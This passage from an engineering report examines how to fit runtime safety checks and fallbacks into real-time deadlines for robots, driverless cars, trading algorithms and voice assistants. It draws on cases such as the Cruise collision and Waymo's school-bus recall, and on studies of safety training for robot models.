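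With a shorter wait, the watchdog would detect a breakdown sooner but would also react to checks that are merely slow. The check described earlier usually takes 5 ms in a 20 ms loop but occasionally takes 60 ms, so the gap between signals reaches 75 ms. A 90 ms watchdog tolerates that gap, but a 25 ms watchdog would stop the arm about every two seconds. Yano and Azumi describe the same tradeoff in driving software, where detecting a missed deadline too late leaves no time to react safely and detecting it too early causes needless switches to the emergency mode.

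A fast car needs most of the available time for braking. Braking from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and 112.5 m. If the car's sensors show that the road is clear for 150 m, it has 37.5 m, or 1.25 seconds, to detect a failed check and start braking. If a bend shortens the sensors' view to 110 m, the car can't stop within that distance, so it has to slow down before the bend even while every check is passing.

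A designer can guarantee that a self-driving car has a way to stop by having its planner attach a braking path to every plan. The checker approves both together. If the checker's next result doesn't arrive in time, the car brakes along the path that was already approved. Someone can still step onto that path after the approval, so a fast sensor check has to keep running during the stop.

### Fallbacks in each setting

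**Robots.** In a protective stop, a safety system halts the robot in a way that lets it resume its task later. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows a machine to cut motor power at once, to brake and then cut power, or to brake and keep the power on to hold its position. Cutting power at once works even if the controller has failed. But it makes a walking robot fall over, and an arm may sag or drop its load unless its brakes and gripper stay closed without power. The designer has to fit brakes and grippers that do this and measure the stopping distance with the heaviest load.

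Slowing down is a milder response that suits cases where a check finishes late. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot that needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s needs only about 6 cm from 0.5 m/s.

More elaborate recoveries can fail. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a separate software layer that monitors a simulated robot, interrupts it and starts a recovery. When conditions drifted during a task, the layer reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. Even in simulation, recovery succeeded only 90.7% of the time, so a real robot would need a plain stop for the cases where it fails.

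An automated vehicle that can't continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that makes a crash less likely. It might stop in its lane, pull over or drive to the next exit. Reaching a safer stopping place requires more of the car to be working. Stopping in lane needs little more than brakes and steering, while pulling over also needs sensors that can detect a cyclist alongside.

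In the Autoware setup that Yano and Azumi describe, the emergency stop relies on dead reckoning, which estimates the car's position from its own motion. Copies of the necessary software run on a second computer, so the stop still works if the main computer fails. They argue that the system must guarantee computing time for the emergency stop ahead of everything else, because it is the last defence.

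**Trading.** The firm uses a kill function to cancel its open orders and halt the algorithm. The command should travel over a connection that doesn't depend on the faulty program. The firm still has the positions it has already taken, and the cancelled orders may include ones that would have reduced its risk. Someone therefore needs the authority to close the remaining positions and a separate working route for doing so.

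When a check fails, a voice assistant can stop talking, change the subject or transfer the call. Stopping partway through a sentence can make the reply more dangerous, for example by cutting "You can take both tablets only if your doctor agrees" to "You can take both tablets". The assistant should follow the interruption with a recorded correction, stored where it will play even if the model or network has failed. On an emergency line, the assistant should not end the call by default.

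### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. In January 2024, Cruise published a review of the technical causes by the engineering firm Exponent.

The Cruise car braked hard, hit the woman and stopped. Its software detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over. The car moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 6 m, at up to 12 km/h, before stopping again.

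The car had already stopped when it took the wrong fallback action, so the problem wasn't a slow check. Pulling over is sensible after another car scrapes a door, but the software chose it because it misread the crash. Sensors and software are especially likely to misread a scene just after an impact, when someone may be lying too close for the cameras to show clearly. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 so they would stay still after a similar collision.

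Another driver may hit the stopped car, but on a city street its hazard lights give other drivers a chance to avoid it. A person under the car can't get out of the way if it moves, so the software should keep the car where it is unless it can rule out that someone is underneath.

A Waymo car responded differently after it hit a student in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

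### Remote staff as a slow check

Waymo's remote agents answer questions and give advice but don't drive the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way connection delay at about 150 ms for US centres and 250 ms for those abroad. A round trip therefore takes about 300 or 500 ms, during which a car at 30 m/s covers 9 or 15 m. If the agent also takes ten seconds to look at the scene and decide, the car covers another 300 m, so remote help is useful only once the car is stationary or can safely carry on without an answer.

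Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven US operators about their remote staff and found that delays varied from company to company. It concluded that each company decides for itself how much delay is dangerous.

Response time also depends on the number of staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 Waymo agents are on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars. If each car requests help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, an average of 25 agents are busy. If 1,000 cars in one city each start requesting help every five minutes, the fleet needs about 117 agents, more than are on duty, so cars have to wait.

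Waymo had a backlog of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests delayed some responses and added to congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of stuck cars could block roads in an earthquake or fire.

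Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the fault seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than one in the cars' software. One car that stops to wait for help is a nuisance, but a shared cause can stop a whole fleet at once. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. Operators should test what happens when many cars request help at once and when none can reach anyone.

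### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until it finishes loading or unloading. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an evaluation after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to do so in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 incidents.

On 10 December, Waymo submitted a recall report covering 3,067 cars (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The report attributes the behaviour to software released in August. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After a change in how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, it could classify a correctly stopped car as an obstruction and make it drive on. The report mentions 12 citations and no collisions, and doesn't mention remote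 staff.

Waymo had already updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made the updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

One later incident did involve a remote agent, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

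That shows that a remote agent gave a wrong answer in one incident. The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't establish why the agent answered "No" or whether the car would have waited otherwise. In December 2025, NHTSA had already told Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which the car or an agent may decide to pass a stopped bus. The request only asks for information, so it doesn't show that staff contributed to the earlier violations.

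Every company that Senator Markey's office questioned claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office argues that the January incident casts doubt on that claim. The challenge is fair, but the remote agent gave the car a wrong fact rather than an instruction to go, and a car may handle the two differently.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the regulator as finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the fix. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query was still open on 20 November.

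In the Cruise collision, the recalled Waymo behaviour and the January incident, the car had stopped or nearly stopped and then moved when it should have stayed put. Ending a fallback is itself an action, so it needs a blocking check. A stationary car usually has several seconds to run one. For a school bus, the car could wait until its own cameras and the remote agent both indicate that the signals are off. It would sometimes wait behind a bus with a jammed stop arm, but that is much less harmful than driving past children who are crossing.

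### When the fallback runs too often

When a fallback interrupts people too often, they override it, loosen its threshold, or switch it off. Citigroup's loosened price limit and Uber's one-second wait before braking are two examples.

If a warehouse robot stops every ten minutes and a worker takes two minutes to restart it, the robot loses 12 minutes of work an hour, and a worker with a quota will look for a way to bypass the check. If the robot instead slows to a quarter of its speed for ten seconds each time, it loses only 45 seconds of work an hour. Slowing down is the better response as long as the slower speed is safe for the hazards in question.

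A system can also switch repeatedly between normal operation and the fallback when verdicts arrive close to the deadline. Requiring, say, ten on-time verdicts in a row before normal operation resumes prevents most of this switching.

Some overrides are legitimate. For example, a worker may need to move a stopped robot arm off a trapped colleague. The designer can provide a slow manual mode so that nobody has to disable the check to do this. Changes to thresholds should need approval from someone who isn't responsible for production output, and should expire after a set time unless that person renews them. The operator should log every fallback and override, because a sudden drop in fallbacks may mean either that the system has improved or that someone has switched off the check.

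## Changing the deployment to make room for a check

When verdicts keep arriving late and the fallback runs too often, the designer can change the deployment instead of the check. A deadline depends partly on physics and partly on decisions about how fast a robot moves, what it carries and which requests an assistant accepts. Revising those decisions can give the check more time, but each revision makes the system slower, less useful or more expensive.

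### Driving more slowly

A car can stop in time if the distance it covers before braking, plus its braking distance, fits within the clear road ahead. At the highest safe speed, the two sides are equal:

v·T + v²/(2b) = d

Here v is the speed, T the reaction time (everything from sensing to the moment the brakes grip, including any check), b the braking and d the length of clear road. Solving for v gives

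v = √(b²T² + 2bd) − bT

A car that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 6 m/s² can travel at up to 13.8 m/s, or about 50 km/h, and still stop within 20 m of clear road. A check that adds 0.3 s lowers this limit to 12.3 m/s, or 44 km/h, which is about 11% less. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how far ahead the road is clear.

| Clear road | Top speed with T = 0.3 s | Top speed with T = 0.6 s | Speed lost |
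|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 6.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s | 20% |
| 20 m | 13.8 m/s | 12.3 m/s | 11% |
| 100 m | 32.9 m/s | 31.2 m/s | 5% |

On a road with a limit of 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and 100 m of clear view, the slower check doesn't slow the car, because the limit is already below both speeds. The car has to slow down only where its view is short, such as between parked cars. The formula assumes the obstacle stands still, so a car that might meet oncoming traffic on a narrow road has to go even slower.

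Reducing the robots' speed by 11% makes each trip take 12% longer, so a warehouse whose robots spend all their time travelling would need 12% more of them to do the same work. But the lower speed also reduces the energy of any collision by about 20%, which helps even when the check misses the hazard.

Slowing down helps less when a robot arm works beside a person, because the person's walking speed sets the deadline. In the earlier example, a person detected at 80 cm left 400 ms, of which stopping the arm took 250 ms and the scanner and tolerance took 50 ms. At half speed with the same braking, the arm stops in 125 ms, and the time for a check rises from 100 to 225 ms. But even an arm that stopped instantly would leave only 350 ms, which is too little for the 500 ms reviewer. To leave enough time for the reviewer with the arm at full speed, the scanner would have to detect people at 1.44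 m, and the factory would have to give up the extra floor space.

### Narrowing the task

Lowering the arm's maximum load also leaves more time for the check. Suppose the arm's moving parts weigh 20 kg and it is allowed to carry up to 10 kg. If the operator lowers that limit to 2 kg, the maximum moving mass falls from 30 to 22 kg. The same brakes then stop the arm in roughly 183 ms instead of 250, so the check can take about 67 ms longer.

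Other restrictions leave the deadline unchanged but reduce the harm from a late or mistaken verdict. If a fence keeps people out of a robot's work area, a missed hazard can break goods but can't injure anyone. An assistant limited to 50 refunds a day of at most $20 each can lose no more than $1,000 a day through refunds, whatever its checks miss.

Limits on force work in the same way. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, allows roughly twice as much force in a brief impact as in a sustained squeeze. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) borrows from it to score simulated robots, counting contact above 200 newtons as a violation and contact at 400 newtons as severe. These thresholds are stand-ins for simulation, and a designer who wants to protect people has to take the limits for each body part from the specification itself.

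The same benchmark gives another reason to keep tasks narrow. Its rule against tilting a held object doesn't apply when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack. If one job combines two kinds of movement and either makes a rule inapplicable, the benchmark drops that rule for the whole job. If a robot had to carry a full cup and then rack a bottle, the tilting rule would therefore not apply while it carried the cup, unless the work were split into two jobs.

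Some restrictions are easier to enforce than others. A processor can check a fixed limit, such as a map boundary or a maximum load, almost instantly. A ban on medical questions needs another check to recognise them, with its own delay and errors. Restricting tools is more reliable than restricting topics because the developer can leave a tool unconnected. For example, an assistant without access to a payment tool can't make a payment, even if a caller persuades it to try.

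The drawback is that the system does less. Users may take refused requests to a less careful service, and the operator will be tempted to widen the task after a few months without an incident. Each time the task widens, the worst possible outcome changes, so the designer has to recalculate the time budget.

### Doing the work beforehand

Some checks can run before the system is in use, when a slow answer does no harm. For a robot approaching a wall, engineers can divide distance and speed into 100 steps each and calculate for all 10,000 combinations whether the robot can still stop. At runtime, the check only has to look up the result for the current distance and speed.

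The states from which a machine can stay safe are called its safe set. A table of these states soon becomes too large to store. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, so a table with 100 steps for each would have 10²⁸ entries. Tayal and Nambi (2026) note in *ShieldVLA* that calculating the table also requires known physics. A table calculated for new brakes therefore becomes wrong as the brakes wear, and looking up a state doesn't reveal the error. Engineers can leave a margin for wear or recalculate the table after each brake test.

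A voice assistant can use answers that people approved in advance, so the model only has to choose among them. Reviewing 1,000 answers at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. The model can still choose the wrong answer, for example by giving the approved dose for a different medicine. When a mix-up could hurt someone, the assistant can name the medicine in its answer and ask the caller to confirm it.

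### Training the model to behave safely

Developers can also train the model itself to avoid unsafe actions. Training changes a network's weights without adding any, so the model runs as fast as before. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeVLA* for a robot that finds and picks up objects in simulated homes.

They counted violations such as getting stuck in a corner, knocking over fragile objects or touching a hot stove. A violation that lasts several steps can count several times. Training then maximised

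task reward − λ × violations

where λ is a penalty that rises while the robot exceeds a limit on violations and falls when it stays below. The comparison is with FLaRe, a method that trains the same kind of model for task success alone.

| Task | Violations per run, FLaRe | Violations per run, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82% | 87% |
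| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91% | 93% |
| Find and pick up | 43.4 | 8.1 | 61% | 64% |

Across the three tasks, violations fell by 84% and success rose slightly. When the researchers made the task impossible, FLaRe averaged 72 violations per run, mostly from moving around clumsily, and SafeVLA averaged 2.2.

The remaining violations result partly from the training target. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's level, which is about 2.3 violations per run for finding an object, so a model can meet the target and still hit something on most runs. *VLSA* (2025) makes the same objection to safety training in general, arguing that such training typically treats safety as a soft objective to be traded against reward rather than as a hard constraint.

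Training also prepares a robot mainly for what the training scenes contained. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the deliberate hazards, it averaged 5.0 violations when finding an object, compared with 1.9 after full training. When they changed the colours in the test scenes, the fully trained robot's average rose to 3.1. They also ran a trained model on a physical robot, but reported only that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation.

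ShieldVLA changes how training balances task progress and safety. A second network estimates whether the robot is still in its safe set. Training rewards only task progress while the robot is in that set, and only getting back to safety when the robot is near the edge. The second network learns from a vision-language model, which scores camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The vision-language model does much the same job as the 500 ms reviewer, but it does it during training, so the finished robot never waits for it.

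Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA had 57% fewer violations than SafeVLA on average over five simulated environments. Their table gives an average reduction of about 47%, or 55% if violations are first totaled across environments. By their stricter measure, which counts a run as successful only if it has no violations, ShieldVLA succeeded in 68% of runs in the best environment and 32% in the worst.

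If a system relies on training alone, nothing stops the dangerous actions that remain after training. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous movement in 100 of every 10,000 tasks, and training reduces this to 16. Without a check, all 16 take effect, whereas a check that catches 90% of them would leave one or two. In practice it might catch fewer, because training tends to remove the obvious dangers first and leave those that are hard to recognise.

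Some evidence suggests that a check still helps after training. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, added one to robot models in six simulated settings, some of which used safety-trained models. When an alarm goes off, the check compares a few of the model's other likely actions and picks one that seems to leave a safe way to finish the task. Violations fell by 1.9% to 57.5%, and success rates stayed within 2.5 percentage points of those without the check. In one selected run, a robot looking for an apple failed without the check, with a violation score of 23. With the check on, it reached the apple, but its score of 11 was still hardly safe.

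Training is a good substitute for a check when there is no room for one and the potential harm is small. A system that could cause larger harm still needs a check, but training reduces how often the check has to intervene.

### Shortening the check

If the designer can't extend the deadline, a smaller model can sometimes replace the slow reviewer. In distillation, engineers run the large reviewer on many recorded cases and train a small model to give the same verdicts. Waymo distills its largest driving models in a similar way. If running time is proportional to size, a model one tenth as large would take 50 ms instead of 500 ms, within the robot arm's 100 ms budget.

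A small checker distilled from a large model copies the large model's mistakes and adds its own, probably in rare scenes, since it was trained on few examples of them. The ShieldVLA experiments hint at this, because vision-language models with fewer than 8 billion parameters tended to give rare images similar scores regardless of what they showed. A check is most needed in rare scenes, and a good average can hide poor performance there, so the designer should test a distilled checker on them separately.

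Dedicated hardware helps most when the check is simple and seldom changes, as with the chips that test trading orders. For a large learned check, the choice is more often between a chip on the machine and a faster one elsewhere. Running the check on the machine removes the network delay, but Jiang and colleagues estimate that a data-centre chip can answer sooner than a robot's own chip, even over 5G. The local chip still works when the connection drops, which matters more for a check that has to meet a hard deadline.

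### Delaying everyone equally

A trader's deadline depends on how fast rivals act, so an exchange can change it with a rule. IEX, a US stock exchange, delays all incoming and outgoing orders by 350 microseconds, according to Fortune (2016). It sends them through a long coil of optical fibre to create the delay.

IEX introduced the delay to protect investors from faster traders. Suppose a pension fund sends orders to buy the same stock to IEX and to another exchange. Without the delay, a fast trader who learns of the purchase on IEX can reach the other exchange before the fund's second order, buy the shares there and sell them to the fund at a higher price. The delay gives the second order time to arrive before the trader learns of the purchase on IEX.

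A delay shared by all competitors puts none of them at a disadvantage, but a fixed delay doesn't by itself give them time for a check. If two firms' orders both wait 350 µs, the firm that sent its order 10 µs earlier still wins, so a firm that adds a 10 µs check before sending still loses. The check has to run during the delay, after the exchange has recorded the order's place in the queue. It would then have 350 µs instead of 1 µs. US rules already let brokers use an exchange's technology to apply their limits, as long as the broker controls the settings.

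Batch auctions would help a firm that runs its own check. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. Orders gain no advantage from arriving earlier within that interval. A firm whose check takes 10 µs falls behind only if news arrives so late in the interval that the check makes it miss an auction its rivals make. With 100 ms intervals, that happens one time in 10,000. A 10 ms check would make the firm miss one auction in ten, and the 500 ms reviewer would make it five auctions late.

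The evidence for batching comes from price data and a theoretical model. Two investments that track the same US share index, one traded in Chicago and one in New York, should move together, but one briefly lags behind the other. Budish and colleagues found that the median length of these gaps fell from 97 ms in 2005 to 7 ms in 2011, while the profit the fastest firm could make from each hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily on speed (one new cable cost an estimated $300 million and saved 3 ms). In the model, ordinary investors pay for this race through worse prices.

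The race for speed also leaves the fastest trading algorithms no room for a safety check. Ladley (2019), in *The Design and Regulation of High Frequency Traders*, observes that these algorithms can be no more than a few lines of code, so being fastest means being less sophisticated.

Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* that defenders of fast trading say it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in. The columnist Matt Levine raises the laissez-faire objection by asking what right a regulator has to stop people who want to trade every hundredth of a nanosecond, though he also thinks the social benefit of going that fast is probably very small. A more practical difficulty is that the exchanges would have to act together, because if only one batches its orders, the race continues on the others.

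Rivals objected to IEX's delay as unfair. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American* reports that the New York Stock Exchange complained that IEX's own order router bypassed the delay. The SEC approved IEX anyway in June 2016, and NYSE later proposed the same 350 µs delay for one of its own markets. Markets Media's *SEC Approves CSX Speed Bump* (2017) describes the Chicago Stock Exchange's version, which exempted orders that offer other traders a price to trade at. Such an exemption may be good for the market, but it gives some competitors the advantage that an equal delay would remove.

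According to the law firm Katten, SEC staff regard a delay of up to one millisecond as too small to matter, so other exchanges must still honour the delayed exchange's prices when they are the best available. The National Law Review adds that each new delay still needs its own review. A 100 ms auction is a hundred times longer than the staff's threshold and would probably need a rule change.

None of this carries over to robots or cars, because their deadlines don't come from competitors.

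### Gaining time in conversation

An approved opening phrase can give a parallel check a head start and can make time for a blocking check. In the earlier voice example, a blocking check had only 200 ms before the silence reached 800 ms.

Suppose the assistant instead plays a recorded "Let me check that" as soon as it detects that the caller has finished, 250 ms after they stop talking. If the phrase lasts a second, it ends at 1,250 ms. The first words of the reply are ready at 600 ms, so the check has 650 ms to run without causing a gap between the phrase and the reply. The 500 ms reviewer fits if its slowest cases also finish within 650 ms.

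The filler phrase must not promise anything, so "Sure, I can do that" is a poor choice when the check may reject the request. Callers will also notice if every answer starts the same way, so the assistant should save the phrase for questions that need the slower check. On an emergency line, the phrase delays help by however long it takes to say.

### When not to deploy

Sometimes none of these changes is enough. The case for not deploying is strongest when no adequate check fits the time available, no safe fallback exists and the harm can't be undone. The system's safety then depends entirely on the model behaving as its developers intended.

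A robot that lifts frail patients out of bed may have no safe fallback. If a patient starts to slip, letting go is dangerous and holding still may be too, and an injury such as a broken hip can't be undone. If the only check that recognises a slipping patient takes 500 ms, and the patient can fall out of the robot's grip in 300 ms, the robot shouldn't lift patients. The hospital could still use it to carry linen. It could also add a sling that holds the patient if the robot fails. That would provide the missing fallback, and the hospital could then reconsider using the robot to lift patients.

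A developer should be able to explain why they believe the system is ready. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) describes one way of doing this for cars that take spoken or written instructions. The developer lists the hazards and builds a safety case, a structured argument whose main claim is that the car is safe enough. They split each claim into smaller ones, such as that the car refuses dangerous instructions and carries out safe ones safely, until evidence can support them. If the argument relies on a check finishing before the car reaches an obstacle, and the developer has no measurements to show that it does, the main claim fails.

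A safety case can also give false comfort, as Knight Capital's review of its own controls did. The people who write it usually want to deploy, so someone who gains nothing from the launch should look for hazards they left out.

High task success isn't enough evidence that a robot is safe. Fan and colleagues tested 15 robot models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks in simulation, and each broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. Some of these violations are trivial, since pushing a nearby object by more than 5 mm counts as one. A developer therefore has to look at which rules the robot broke and how badly.

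The main argument against holding a system back is that the alternative may be worse. A robot that searches a burning building may meet all three conditions, but so may sending a firefighter, and sending nobody could leave people to die. The system should be compared with what would actually happen without it. For the hospital robot, the alternative is two nurses and a hoist, which is slower and more expensive but already has a way to stop safely.
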